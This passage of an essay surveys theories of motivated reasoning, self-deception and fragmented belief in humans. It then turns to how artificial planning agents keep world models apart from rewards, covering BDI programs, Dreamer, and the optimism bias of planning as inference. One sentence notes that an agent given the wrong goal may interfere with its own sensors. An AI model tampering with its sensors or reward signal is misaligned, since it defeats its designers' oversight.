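People learn from experience that taking a good opposing argument seriously sometimes changes their minds. If they would dislike changing their minds, the thought of reading the argument becomes unpleasant too, and they find something else to do. They don't have to intend to deceive themselves, and may sincerely wish they were more willing to read it. The same mechanism could explain the biased memory search that Kunda described, and why people stop searching early when they like the answer.

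Anxious rumination seems to contradict Byrnes's claim that an appealing ending keeps a search going. A parent whose child is late home imagines an injury, then an arrest, then a murder, although she finds all of these thoughts horrible. Byrnes accepts the counterexample and explains it by involuntary attention. A person with a very itchy arm may discard one unpleasant thought about it, but her attention is stuck on the arm, so her next thought will be about it too. Byrnes proposes that anxiety holds the parent's attention in the same way.

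The explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because valence can explain why people avoid an unpleasant possibility and involuntary attention can explain why they dwell on it. The theory would need an independent way to predict which will prevail. In Engelmann and colleagues' experiments, for example, participants were wishful on average, but some consistently expected the worst. Byrnes's theory is compatible with both patterns but does not predict which one a given person will show.

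Byrnes describes a second way that goals can affect beliefs. He thinks the brain also treats valence as a kind of sensation, a feature like colour or shape, and uses it when sorting things into categories. A man who approves of religion but dislikes Scientology may feel that Scientology isn't really a religion. His concept of religion includes his approval, so something he dislikes seems not to belong, even if he hasn't avoided any evidence.

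Apparent bias can be partly a misunderstanding. In a study from 2000, Melissa Finucane and colleagues asked people about technologies such as nuclear power and food preservatives, and found that they tended to rate those with high benefits as low in risk. Byrnes suggests that some respondents thought a question about benefits was asking whether the technology was good overall. Feelings can also be evidence. Good qualities often go together, so a company that makes excellent mufflers probably makes decent tyres, and someone who treats a general liking as a clue will sometimes be right. The mistake is to give the clue more weight than its likelihood ratio supports.

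Byrnes's theory explains why people are accurate about many things they care about. People rarely deceive themselves about whether they packed an umbrella, because they get wet if they are wrong, and after enough wet days they learn to check. A mistaken political opinion rarely has such consequences for the person who holds it. Byrnes recommends making it less unpleasant to be wrong and taking pride in looking for one's own mistakes, so that the thought of checking becomes attractive. This advice follows from the theory, but he offers no experiment showing how well it works. He also suspects that any practical system able to direct its own thinking, including an artificial one, will have some version of the problem.

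### A short-sighted planner

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, divides the mind differently in *Why Motivated Reasoning?* He proposes that it has an older planner that looks for whatever will feel good soon, and a newer one, perhaps largely confined to humans, that considers distant consequences and what other people will think. In his example, it is ten in the evening and he has been playing the computer game Civilization for hours. He knows he should go to bed, but finds himself thinking that this turn isn't a natural place to stop and that half an hour won't make much difference.

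The older planner still works by trying outputs until one brings something pleasant. In humans, some of those outputs go to the newer planner, which can end the game. So the older planner tries one thought after another and retains those that keep the newer planner from ending it. It can do this without understanding truth or deception. It retains the thought "Half an hour won't make much difference" because the game continues afterward.

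Wentworth doesn't think letting goals influence beliefs ever helped our ancestors. He argues that long-range planning was valuable enough to spread despite this flaw, and that it is too recent for evolution to have removed the flaw. By his own reasoning, clear evidence of motivated reasoning in many other mammals would count against him, since evolution would have had much longer to correct it. Byrnes, in reply, asks how anyone could tell whether a dog or a mouse reasons this way. He also doubts that evolution could have removed the flaw, because he thinks it comes with any brain that searches for thoughts that seem good. He therefore thinks its persistence needs no more explanation than humans' inability to fly.

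The evidence for two planners is mostly that we feel as though we have them. O'Reilly's *Unraveling the Mysteries of Motivation* gives some support to part of this idea. O'Reilly argues that people tend to favour quick and safe rewards when choosing a new goal, but find a goal hard to give up once they are pursuing it, which would explain both putting off one's taxes and playing a game for too long. However, he describes two states of one motivational system, not one planner misleading another, and his article is about what people pursue rather than what they believe.

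Another difficulty is that some wishful beliefs bring no obvious short-term reward. One of Wentworth's readers mentioned gamblers who expect their next lottery ticket to win. The older planner would gain from this only if the expectation was itself enjoyable, which would make the theory similar to the one Oster and colleagues used to explain why people avoid genetic tests. Another reader suggested that the brain might misjudge what it controls. It might treat "I will be tired tomorrow if I stay up" as something it can change, like the decision to stay up. Planning as inference (working out what to do by assuming success and inferring the steps) could be prone to this mistake.

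### How a biased belief might be useful

The biologist Robert Trivers suggested in 1976 that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others better. He and the psychologist William von Hippel developed the idea in 2011. Liars may give themselves away because they are nervous, because they try too hard to control their behaviour, or because it takes effort to keep a false story consistent with what they know. Someone who believes her own story has none of these problems. If others discover that it is false, they may also punish her less than if she had knowingly lied.

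Alexander accepts that this could explain why self-deception evolved, but says it doesn't explain how. Genes act by producing proteins, and it is hard to see how a few genetic changes could make a brain distort only those beliefs where distortion helps it persuade others. If the brain already used reinforcement to guide its thinking, evolution would have had much less to add, because learning could favour whatever beliefs won people approval. Byrnes similarly thinks the persuasion theory is "probably true on the margin", but regards the basic tendency as a consequence of how brains search.

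The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole describe two ways a belief could benefit the person who holds it, even if she never tells anyone. It may be pleasant, like the expectation of a healthy life, or it may motivate her. A motivating belief can help people who give too little weight to the future. Suppose a project takes a student 4 units of effort on Monday and has a 50% chance of bringing her a benefit of 10 later. Its expected benefit is 5, so on Sunday she wants to do it. But when Monday comes, she counts later benefits at only 60% of their value. The project now seems worth 0.6 × 5 = 3, and she gives up. If she had managed to believe her chance of success was 70%, it would have seemed worth 4.2, and she would have gone ahead.

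Here one error compensates for another, so on Sunday she has a reason to forget discouraging feedback, much as Zimmermann's participants seem to have done. This works only within limits. If she raised her estimate to 90%, a project costing 5.2 would seem worth 5.4 to her, and she would take it on even though it was worth only 5.

Cushman (2019) argues in *Rationalization is rational* that rationalisation can pass useful information from one part of the mind to another. A person rationalises when she acts, then makes up beliefs and desires that would have justified the action, and adopts them. Instincts, habits and social norms influence what people do without going through their explicit beliefs, but they may reflect things that are true. By asking what would make sense of her action, a person can extract some of that information in a form she can reason with.

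A hiker steps back from a ledge out of habit and concludes that it must be unstable. If her habit makes her step back from 60% of unstable ledges and 20% of stable ones, the likelihood ratio is 3, and she is right to become more suspicious. Cushman calls rationalisation a useful fiction because it attributes reasons to processes that had none. But it is useful only when the action depended on the facts. Another man pours himself another drink because he wants one, and concludes that he must have had an unusually hard day. He would have poured it on any other day too, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and his action is no evidence about the day.

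### Private, harmful and persuasive self-deception

Wentworth tests the persuasion theory on three everyday cases. In the late-night game, there is nobody else to persuade. A defender could say that people rehearse excuses for an imagined audience, or that a habit formed in company carries over into private life, but as Wentworth says, few would have predicted this case from the theory. Wentworth's own account and Byrnes's both easily explain it, because it is pleasant to think that staying up is harmless. Bénabou and Tirole's first benefit fits too, but their second does not, since the belief weakens the player's long-term plan. Cushman's account fits poorly because it treats rationalisation as explaining an action already taken, and this excuse comes before the next turn and helps to bring it about.

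One man's evenings are weak evidence, but laboratory work supports the same conclusion. In experiments by Engelmann and colleagues, threats biased participants' judgements even though they had nobody to convince. This is hard to explain if people deceive themselves only when they need to persuade others, but it fits the view that unpleasant possibilities are harder to think about.

Wentworth's second case is that people often make up a story in which they did nothing wrong, even when it is fairly obvious that apologising would win them more goodwill. By-product theories can easily explain this, since the thought of being at fault hurts now and the benefits of an apology come later.

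The case is weaker evidence against the adaptive theories than Wentworth suggests. A tendency can help on average even if it does harm most times it operates, like the readiness to flee in Nesse's animals. If denying fault occasionally saved our ancestors from a very severe punishment, a general readiness to deny it could have been beneficial overall. Nobody seems to have measured how often such denials help and how often they hurt, so this defence is as speculative as the objection. Bénabou and Tirole's theory also allows for harm, because a belief that protects a person's self-image today may harm her more later than it helps her now. Cushman's theory applies least to this case, because the person who refuses to apologise isn't learning from an instinct that tracked who was to blame.

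The third case favours the persuasion theory. Wentworth imagines that he has kept his partner waiting for two hours because he was enjoying a conversation. If he can convince himself that this was justified, he will find it easier to convince his partner. The theory predicts that people deceive themselves more when they have more need to persuade others, and researchers have tested this by giving people something to argue for.

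In 2022, Peter Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and Joël van der Weele published the best-known field evidence, which came from two international debating competitions. These competitions randomly assign debaters to argue for or against a motion, so their earlier opinions can't explain which side they are on. The researchers asked debaters about facts relevant to the motion and the strength of their position, and paid them for accurate answers. Debaters' beliefs about the facts shifted towards the side they had to defend, and they became more confident in its case. The effects were smaller than in laboratory studies, but they persisted after debaters had heard an hour of arguments from both sides, and when the researchers paid ten times as much for accuracy.

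This is good evidence that a need to persuade can change beliefs, but it doesn't show that the change evolved for that purpose. A debater spends her preparation time thinking of arguments for one side. If she doesn't allow for how one-sided that sample is, this selection neglect could change her beliefs even without wishful thinking. Byrnes would add that she wants her side to win, so arguments for it come to mind more easily. The hour of debate should have partly corrected the one-sided sample, yet the effect persisted. That persistence is also slightly hard for the persuasion theory to explain, because a debater has no further use for the belief once the debate is over.

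An earlier laboratory study by Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019) comes closer to testing whether self-deception helps. After participants had taken a difficult test, the researchers told half of them that they could earn money by convincing others face to face that they had done well. This group then gave higher private estimates of their own performance than the others did. The researchers also gave imperfect feedback that raised some participants' confidence by chance, and those participants were more persuasive. Confidence therefore helped, at least in a short conversation with a stranger, but an experiment of this kind cannot settle whether the same benefit shaped human evolution.

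By-product theories can accommodate these results, because the chance to earn money makes it pleasant to think that one did well. But while people who stood to gain by persuading others became overconfident, people in Engelmann and colleagues' fifth experiment, who stood to gain money if a particular pattern appeared, showed no wishful thinking. This is a small reason to doubt that the by-product explanation is enough, since the need to persuade may add something that an ordinary hope of gain does not. However, the persuaders were judging their own intelligence, and people may be readier to flatter themselves than to misread a pattern on a screen. A better test would ask everyone the same question and pay some people if a claim turned out to be true and others if they persuaded a listener of it.

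## Beliefs kept apart from one another in the human mind

A person may have two conflicting beliefs on the same question and use them on different occasions, whereas the explanations so far mostly assume that she has only one, which a wish can strengthen or weaken. A debater who comes to accept her side's facts during a debate might still rely on her old view when she votes. This is fragmentation, the other meaning of compartmentalisation. It means that goals could cause trouble without changing any belief, by affecting which one a person uses. There is good evidence that people store conflicting information, but it is harder to show that they believe both sides of a contradiction.

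### An atlas instead of a map

In 1982 the philosopher David Lewis described three beliefs he had once held about Princeton: that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that the railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Any two of these could be true, but not all three. Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, imagines how such a person would behave. When someone asks him which way is north, he points across the street if he is on Nassau Street and along the tracks if he is beside the railway. To get from one to the other, he treats them as parallel and sets off at right angles.

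Egan objects to the idea that the man has a single, inconsistent picture of the town, because he never acts on one. Someone who thought Princeton was geometrically impossible might not know where to turn, but this man always follows a consistent map. Egan borrows the philosopher Seth Yalcin's comparison of a person's beliefs to an atlas. On the street, the man uses a page that shows the street and the railway both running east–west, and by the tracks he uses another that shows both running north–south.

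People may also use two separate sets of beliefs at once. Robert Stalnaker described a shrewd chess player who cannot put his strategy into words. In Egan's version, the player plays expertly while giving other people sincere but terrible advice about their games. A theory of fragmentation therefore has to specify which activities a belief guides, as well as when it guides them.

Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, compare memory to a phone book. In the early 1980s, hackers prized "reverse" phone books, which listed the same entries in order of number. An ordinary book contained the same information, but finding the owner of a number could mean reading every page. Memory can likewise make a fact easy to recall from one cue and hard to recall from another. In their example, Jack can say immediately that Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H, but he can't remember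 who lives in 23-H. Similarly, many people have to think before they can name an English word ending in "mt", even though they have known for years how to spell "dreamt".

Elga and Rayo represent a person's beliefs with an "access table", which lists the information available to her in each kind of situation. If each row contains probabilities, Savage's formula for the value of an act becomes

U_c(f) = Σ P_c(s) × u(f(s)),

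where c is the situation and P_c gives the probabilities available in it. When Jack has a letter for Beatrice Ogden, his P_c for 23-H is close to 1. When he wants to call a greeting through the door of 23-H, he spreads his probability over many names. His utilities need not affect either set of probabilities, but they could affect which situation he puts himself in.

With enough rows, a table like this could fit any behaviour. Norby argues in *Against fragmentation* that the approach risks being empty. If a fragment is "active" whenever it guides behaviour, we learn from the theory only that people act on a belief when they act on it. He also points out that people act on claims they don't believe. Someone who hears a stranger described as "the man with the gold tooth" may accept the description for the sake of conversation while knowing that the tooth isn't gold.

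Elga and Rayo respond by keeping the situations broad enough for the table to describe a real pattern. This works for Jack if he has the same trouble with every neighbour, but it works less well for reasoning that takes many steps. Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, notes that people can often combine two or three facts but not seven or eight, as when a poor chess player overlooks a checkmate. He considers fragmentation promising but crude, because information may also be badly indexed or in the wrong format for the task. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* likewise distinguishes fragmentation from another explanation of why people can't use everything they know.

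### Separate stores in memory

Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021), in *The Fragmentation of Belief*, try to answer the charge that fragmentation is an empty idea with a theory of how memory works. They propose that people keep information in separate stores, usually labelled by the place where they learned it. Someone who learns a new word in a café, for instance, should recall it more easily when reminded of the café. On their account, the mind removes contradictions within a store but not between stores. A belief may also have copies in several stores, which makes it harder to change.

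Conditioning experiments fit well with the idea that a mind can keep conflicting beliefs apart. A dog that learns in one room that a bell means food can later learn in another room that it doesn't. When the dog returns to the first room, it salivates at the bell again, so the second lesson evidently did not erase the first.

Evidence from human reasoning is more open to dispute. In 1994 Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert gave people thirteen messages about a warehouse fire. One message said there were oil paint and gas cylinders in the room where the fire began, and the next corrected this. Ten minutes later, 90% of participants still referred to these materials when answering questions about the fire, though over 90% also remembered the correction. Bendaña and Mandelbaum suggest that the original claim and the correction were stored separately. But the correction left participants without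 an explanation for the fire, so those who answered "burning paint" to a question about toxic fumes may just have been giving the only explanation they had.

Bendaña and Mandelbaum also cite a 2008 study in which Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people to guess such things as the percentage of the world's airports that are in the United States, and later asked them to guess again. The average of the two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone, especially when the guesses were three weeks apart. Averaging helps when errors partly cancel. If one guess is 10 points too high and the other 6 too low, their average is only 2 too high. Bendaña and Mandelbaum infer that the guesses drew on different stores of beliefs, but a single store would produce the same result if people consulted a different random sample of it each time. Bendaña and Mandelbaum suspect that the mind is somewhere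 between fully fragmented and a single web of belief.

### Old intuitions and contradictory conspiracies

Learning science does not seem to erase people's earlier ideas. In 2012 Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel asked 150 university students to judge 200 scientific statements as quickly as possible. Intuition and science agree on some of the statements, such as "the moon revolves around the Earth", but conflict on others, such as "the Earth revolves around the sun". Despite years of science education, the students were slower and less accurate when the two conflicted. This happened in all ten subjects tested, which included astronomy, genetics and fractions.

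The statements in each pair involve similar ideas, so difficult vocabulary is unlikely to explain the delay. The delay shows that an old intuition can still interfere with an answer. It is less clear whether the students still believed the intuition. A person can find it intuitive that the sun goes round the Earth, yet reject the idea and never act on it.

The best-known evidence that people believe outright contradictions has held up less well. In 2012 Michael Wood, Karen Douglas and Robbie Sutton surveyed 137 students about the death of Princess Diana. Students who were more inclined to believe that she had been murdered were also more inclined to believe that she had faked her death. In a second survey, of 102 students, those who found it more plausible that Osama bin Laden was already dead when American forces raided his compound also found it more plausible that he was still alive. Both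 correlations were weak, and a general suspicion that the authorities were hiding something seemed to explain the second.

A positive correlation does not require anyone to believe both theories. Suppose 100 people rate two contradictory theories from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true):

| Number of people | Rating of murder theory | Rating of faked-death theory |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 1 |
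| 20 | 5 | 3 |
| 20 | 3 | 5 |

Although nobody rates both theories above the midpoint of 4, the correlation across all 100 people is about 0.69 because most people firmly reject both. Among the 40 who take either theory seriously, the correlation is −1.

Jan-Willem van Prooijen and colleagues found much the same thing in real data in 2023. In studies with more than 7,000 people, the positive correlations came mainly from people who disbelieved both theories. The correlations are therefore not good evidence that people believe contradictory conspiracy theories, though some people may. A person can also reasonably give both theories about Diana some probability, as a detective might suspect two people of a crime that only one of them committed.

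### Believing against the evidence

People sometimes appear to believe things while knowing that the evidence is against them. *Can Compartmentalization Make Sense of an Agent Holding Inconsistent Beliefs?* (Lengbeyer, 2025) proposes that this happens because people store beliefs in clusters tied to familiar activities. If a belief is in one cluster and the evidence against it is in another, a person can know the evidence without using it to correct the belief.

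The philosopher Simon Evnine objects that an agent in a complicated world needs to draw on everything relevant that she knows. He accepts that divisions can help in unusual cases, such as Peter Geach's example of a Japanese astronomer who sometimes treats the sun as a god and sometimes as a natural body. But he asks in what sense a person holds a belief if she ignores it when it is relevant. Lengbeyer replies that a belief can be relevant to a topic without being useful for the task, and that a simplified idea may serve better. For example, a walker can plan her route as though the ground were flat.

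Lisa Bortolotti raises a harder case, in which people notice an inconsistency and refuse to correct it. Her main example comes from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In it, a disease is expected to kill 600 people. Most respondents prefer a programme that will certainly save 200 to one with a one-third chance of saving everybody. If the first programme is described as one in which 400 people will die, most prefer the gamble. Some stand by both answers even after learning that the choices are the same. Bortolotti argues that storing thoughts separately can't explain this, because people who have both thoughts in mind at once should feel bound to reconcile them.

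Lengbeyer answers that people face different practical tasks under the two descriptions, and that thoughts which seem simultaneous may instead alternate very quickly. The second claim is hard to test, since almost any conflict could be a quick alternation. The example also concerns preferences, so it is weak evidence about belief.

Lengbeyer's answer to Evnine is more convincing but has an awkward consequence. If a person's goals determine her task, and her task determines which evidence she uses, then her goals determine that evidence too. Lengbeyer largely accepts this and thinks people's beliefs can be more like special-purpose tools than general convictions. This may describe people accurately, but it doesn't make the resulting beliefs reasonable. In *Encapsulated Failures*, Jenkin (2025) argues that a belief is still irrational if it fails to respond to evidence stored elsewhere in the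 mind, but less so than if the failure came from carelessness or vanity.

Dan Kahan sees nothing irrational in some of these cases. On the blog of his research project, Cultural Cognition, he describes doctors and scientists who use the theory of evolution at work but reject it at home. He calls this "cognitive dualism". Accepting evolution helps them do their jobs, while rejecting it expresses their membership of a religious community. When interviewers asked about the contradiction, some shrugged, and others said that the evolution they accepted and the evolution they rejected were "entirely different things". Kahan argues there is no conflict, because being a good doctor is compatible with being a good member of the community.

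A person can pursue both goals at once, even though the two claims about human origins contradict each other. Kahan's examples suggest that a strong wish to belong need not stop someone from learning and using an unwelcome theory. He cites research in which religious students who rejected evolution learned it as readily as those who accepted it. However, the evidence about working scientists and doctors comes largely from interviews, and it is hard to tell from an interview whether someone holds both beliefs or only one. A doctor might treat evolution as a working assumption without believing it, or he might believe it everywhere and deny it at home to keep the peace. Kahan says that such people use their disbelief at home to show commitment to a community, but they could also do this by only claiming to disbelieve.

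### Loyalty and pay for accuracy

Political surveys raise the same problem on a larger scale. Supporters of the party in power tend to describe the economy more favorably than their opponents do. They may believe what they say, or they may be saying it to support their side. In 2015 two teams of political scientists tried to find out which by paying people for correct answers.

John Bullock and colleagues found that modest payments for correct answers reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers by about 60%. When they also paid a smaller amount for answering "don't know", the gap fell by about 80%. This suggests that many people who gave their party's answer didn't know the correct one. Suppose a respondent thinks five answers are equally likely, and the correct one earns a dollar. A guess is worth 20 cents on average, so if "don't know" pays 30 cents, she should choose it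 unless giving her party's answer is worth more than 10 cents to her.

Markus Prior, Gaurav Sood and Kabir Khanna found that the gap narrowed similarly in nationally representative surveys about economic conditions. An on-screen appeal to answer accurately also reduced it, even without payment. Many respondents had apparently answered a factual question with their opinion of the president, and needed only a reminder to answer it accurately.

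Pay therefore shows that ordinary surveys exaggerate how much partisans disagree about facts. It does not show exactly what they believed before the offer. Suppose there are two possible answers, and a respondent gives probability p to the one that flatters her party. A correct answer earns her m, and giving the flattering answer is worth an extra e to her. She will give it whenever

p > ½ − e/(2m).

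If e is 0.5, the threshold is 0.25 when m is 1 and 0.45 when m is 5, so more pay brings her answer closer to her real estimate. But the formula has the same form as the one for relief in Rigoli's model, where the extra benefit came from believing something rather than saying it. A gap that narrows with pay could therefore fit either explanation.

Payment may also make people think harder and recall facts they would otherwise have ignored. The unpaid and paid answers might then both be real beliefs, held in different fragments. Or people might report whatever they expect the researchers to mark as correct, as a student who rejects evolution can do in a biology exam. Any gap that remains despite payment is just as ambiguous, because some people may value loyalty more than the money. Still, loyalty is unlikely to explain every bias, since higher pay did not remove the bias in the private estimates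 of the debaters Schwardmann and colleagues studied.

### The pressure to be consistent

If people can store contradictions so easily, something must normally stop them from acting on both beliefs at once. Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, published in 1957, holds that people find inconsistency uncomfortable and try to resolve it. In Bendaña and Mandelbaum's version, two stores can contradict each other for years without causing discomfort. But if something activates both together, the mind merges them and deletes or sets aside the weaker belief.

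Merging can favour some beliefs over others. Bendaña and Mandelbaum think that nearly everyone has a deep-seated belief in being good and intelligent, with copies throughout memory. They use this belief to explain why people often come to like a group more if joining it was painful. On their account, a recruit who has suffered to join the Marines unconsciously reasons that only an idiot would go through this for something she disliked. She believes she is not an idiot, so she concludes that she must like the Marines. She removes the inconsistency by keeping the belief she would least like to give up. They cite studies consistent with this explanation, in which people with low self-esteem did not show the usual effect.

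A 2024 study cast doubt on one of the main sources of evidence for dissonance theory. In these experiments, people usually write an essay against their own opinion. Some are told they are free to refuse, while others are simply told to write it. According to the theory, those given a choice should feel more dissonance because they can't blame the experimenter, so their opinions should move closer to the position in their essay. David Vaidis and colleagues tested this with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories across 19 countries and found no significant difference between the two groups.

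People who wrote against their own view did end up more favourable to it than people who wrote about something neutral. Dissonance could have caused this, but so could thinking about only one side while writing the essay, much as preparing a speech may persuade a debater. The result makes it unwise to assume that a strong general drive will bring a person's conflicting beliefs into line. However, Vaidis and colleagues tested only one kind of experiment, so inconsistency may still bother people in some cases, and painful initiations may still have an effect.

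### Why minds fragment, and what selects the fragment

Egan's earlier article, *Seeing and believing* (2008), argues that unifying people's beliefs would not always make them more rational. If a person can't help forming some beliefs unreliably, fragmentation may protect their other beliefs by confining the unreliable ones to a few contexts. Egan also imagines a student who becomes convinced in a philosophy class that nothing causes anything. She can defend this view in class and still rely on causes when she plays billiards.

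Keeping beliefs apart might instead save effort. Lewis's three beliefs about Princeton conflict only when taken together, so checking them in pairs would never reveal the mistake. A person with 1,000 beliefs would have to check about 166 million sets of three. If she divided them into 20 groups of 50 and checked only within each group, she would have to check 392,000. She would miss some contradictions but could finish checking. Johnston (2022), in *Contradictions and the structure of reasoning*, similarly argues that it is generally better to draw on inconsistent beliefs than to force the whole system to be consistent. Dividing beliefs by context also makes them faster to retrieve, since a driver in Baltimore rarely needs what she knows about the streets of New Brunswick.

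Alternatively, fragmentation may be a side effect of how memory works. A cue brings back some memories and not others, and there may never have been enough selection pressure for a mechanism that reconciles them all to evolve. The everyday examples fit this explanation, or the saving of effort, better than they fit a defence. Failing to think of "dreamt" doesn't protect a person from anything, and Shtulman and Valcarcel's students had no obvious reason to hold on to childhood ideas about fractions. But once the divisions exist, a person could use them defensively by avoiding whatever would remind her of an unwelcome belief.

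Fragmentation can protect accurate beliefs from a wish, much as the memory of bad feedback seems to have survived in Zimmermann's experiment. But this helps little if the wish also determines which beliefs a person consults. In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Rayo and Elga apply expected utility to the choice of what to think about next. This is a proper use of goals, but the calculation goes wrong if it counts comfort as part of the utility.

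Suppose the caretaker is at home in his flat, where he remembers many uneventful winters and gives a fire a probability of 0.005. With some effort he could recall the boiler's repair history. He thinks there is a 10% chance that it would raise his estimate to 0.041, and a 90% chance that it would lower it to 0.001. If he doesn't try to recall it, he will stay silent, and his expected loss will be 0.5. If he does, he will sound the alarm only at the higher estimate, and his expected loss will fall to 0.1 × 0.959 + 0.9 × 0.1, or about 0.19. Trying is therefore worthwhile unless the effort adds more than 0.31 to his loss. But if the higher estimate would also cause him 4 units of distress, trying adds 0.4 to his expected loss, which is more than the 0.31 reduction, so he will leave the memory alone. His wish for a quiet night has not changed what he remembers in the flat or what he would remember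 beside the boiler.

The extraversion studies Kunda described are compatible with this, but they do not show that people's memories were divided into lasting groups or that people switch between such groups for comfort.

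## World models and rewards in artificial planning agents

Engineers can decide which parts of an artificial agent its goals may affect. In the standard design, a world model predicts what each action would lead to, and another part uses a goal or a reward to choose between those predictions. This separation is fairly easy to build but also easy to lose. The clearest example is a method that treats planning as a kind of inference, which can make an agent far too confident that chance events will go its way. Some designers give up part of the separation deliberately. Even an agent with accurate beliefs may interfere with its own sensors if its designers have given it the wrong goal.

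### Programs with beliefs, desires and intentions

The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in 1987 that people need intentions as well as beliefs and desires, because nobody has time to constantly reconsider everything. In the early 1990s Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff turned this idea into a design for computer programs. A belief-desire-intention program keeps separate stores for its beliefs, its desires and its intentions, which are the plans it has committed to. On each pass through a loop, it finds the plans that suit its current beliefs and desires, commits to some of them, carries out a step, and updates its beliefs from its sensors. It then drops any intention that it has achieved or now believes to be impossible.

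Rao and Georgeff's logic also requires an agent to believe that its goals are possible. An agent could satisfy this rule by giving up a goal it believes is impossible or by persuading itself that the goal is possible. The loop allows only the first, because sensor reports can change beliefs and beliefs can change intentions, but no step copies a desire into the agent's beliefs. The logic also keeps beliefs from turning into goals, so someone who intends to have a tooth filled and believes that it will hurt need not intend the pain.

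*A Qualitative Theory of Cognitive Attitudes and their Change* (2021) expresses the separation even more directly. Its logic ranks possible worlds twice for each agent, once by plausibility and once by desirability, and the two rankings don't interact. To represent a wishful thinker, a designer has to add a constraint under which the agent believes whatever it strongly desires unless it has a reason to believe the contrary. The designer can also leave that constraint out. But programmers usually write the plans and many of the beliefs in this kind of system by hand, and the separation is harder to check in an agent that learns its own model of the world.

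### Learning what happens and learning what to do

In model-based reinforcement learning, the world model learns from prediction error, while reward trains the choice of action. Gläscher and colleagues found a similar division in the brain. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a preprint survey of more than 400 works, describes current systems as having the same two parts, one that predicts and one that chooses.

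Danijar Hafner and colleagues developed Dreamer, a system that learns a world model from recorded experience and then practises on imagined sequences of events inside it. When an imagined sequence goes badly, the training adjusts the part that chooses actions but not the world model, so Dreamer can't improve its results by making the model's predictions more favourable. The world model also learns to predict rewards, but these predictions are beliefs about rewards, and overestimates count as errors just as underestimates do.

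Goals still influence what the model learns, because they determine where the agent goes. Chu and colleagues count this as an advantage, since the agent's own experience makes the model more accurate in the situations that matter for its decisions. This influence need not bias the model. Suppose a robot has tried one door 900 times and another 10 times. The model estimates how often each door opens when the robot pushes it, so the second estimate is less certain but not biased. The man in Byrnes's example, who read fifty stories about violent socialists, went wrong because his world model learned only what to expect in the next story.

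The robot's protection can fail, however, when the robot selects its evidence in a way that its model can't allow for. Suppose the robot pushes the second door only when it hears that the lock is open, but its model doesn't record the sound. The model will then overestimate how often the door opens.

A planner can also be too optimistic when its model is accurate on average. Suppose ten plans are all worth 0, and the model's estimate for each is independently equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The planner picks the plan with the highest estimate, so it will expect 1 and get 0 unless all ten estimates are too low, which happens once in 1,024 times. The planner's wishes have not altered any estimate, but picking the highest one favours plans that the model overestimates. This is another form of selection neglect, because the planner treats the best of ten estimates as though it were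 the only one. Carrying out the plan will expose the error, though the planner may be worse off by then.

The most advanced systems in Chu and colleagues' classification revise their own world models when their predictions fail. This trigger matters for separating goals from beliefs because a disappointing result can still be one the model predicted correctly. A robot that expects to lose a game and then loses has no reason to change its model.

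### Planning backwards from success

Ordinary inference works back from an observation to its probable cause. Planning as inference works back from success to the actions that would probably have come before it. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, explains how. One adds an imaginary event to the world model, namely that the agent did well, and makes it more probable when the reward r is higher:

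P(success | s, a) = exp(r(s, a)),

where s is the state and a is the action. If rewards can be positive, exp(r) may be greater than 1, and one treats it as a weight instead of a probability. The planner then assumes that it succeeded at every step, and uses Bayes' rule to infer what it did. Each possible course of events receives a weight of

P(course of events) × exp(total reward).

If every action has only one possible result, this works well, because the best course of events simply gets the most weight. The trouble comes when results depend partly on chance. Suppose an agent can take a sure payment of 1 or a gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing. Given that it gambled and succeeded, the probability that it won is

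0.01 × e¹⁰ / (0.01 × e¹⁰ + 0.99 × e⁰) = 220.3/221.3, or more than 0.99.

The planner scores each option by the logarithm of its total weight. The gamble scores ln(221) ≈ 5.4 and the sure payment scores ln(e¹) = 1, so the planner strongly prefers the gamble, even though it is worth only 0.1 on average.

The arithmetic is correct. If a woman hears that a gambler came home delighted, she can reasonably infer that he won, but she would be wrong to conclude that she would probably win too. A planner that assumes success draws conclusions about its luck as well as its actions, but it can choose only its actions. Levine describes the error as assuming that the agent can control the dynamics (the probabilities of what follows each action), with a penalty for departing from the true ones. In the example, pretending that the gamble nearly always wins raises the expected reward to 9.96, and subtracting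 the penalty of 4.56 leaves 5.4.

Economists have used the same formula to describe human wishful thinking. Caplin and Leahy (2019), in *Wishful Thinking*, imagine a person who enjoys looking forward to good outcomes, and who chooses her beliefs to maximise that enjoyment, less a cost for departing from what an objective observer would believe. Her chosen probability for each state of the world ω is proportional to

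P(ω) × exp(θ × u(ω)),

where P(ω) is the objective probability, u(ω) is her utility and θ measures how easily she can distort her beliefs. When θ is 1 and utility equals reward, this gives the planner's answer. In one of their examples, a task costs 1 if she does it now. If she waits, it will cost 0.5 if she turns out to be free tomorrow and 2 if she is busy, and the two are equally likely. Waiting costs 1.25 on average, so she should act now. But with θ at 1 she believes that she has an 82% chance of being free, expects waiting to cost only 0.77, and puts the task off.

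Caplin and Leahy point out that her choices would look exactly like those of someone with accurate beliefs and unusual tastes, as with the two caretakers who both sound the alarm. They also note that this kind of wishful thinking has a limit, since no utility can make her believe in an outcome with an objective probability of zero.

The amount of optimism depends on the size of the rewards. Levine's method divides every reward by an adjustable temperature, α, which is therefore equivalent to 1/θ. The table gives scores in the original units of reward, and the sure payment always scores 1.

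| Temperature α | Inferred chance of winning | Gamble's score | Gamble's score with fixed dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 9.5 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 99.6% | 5.4 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 60% | 1.8 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 2.7% | 0.17 | 0.1 |

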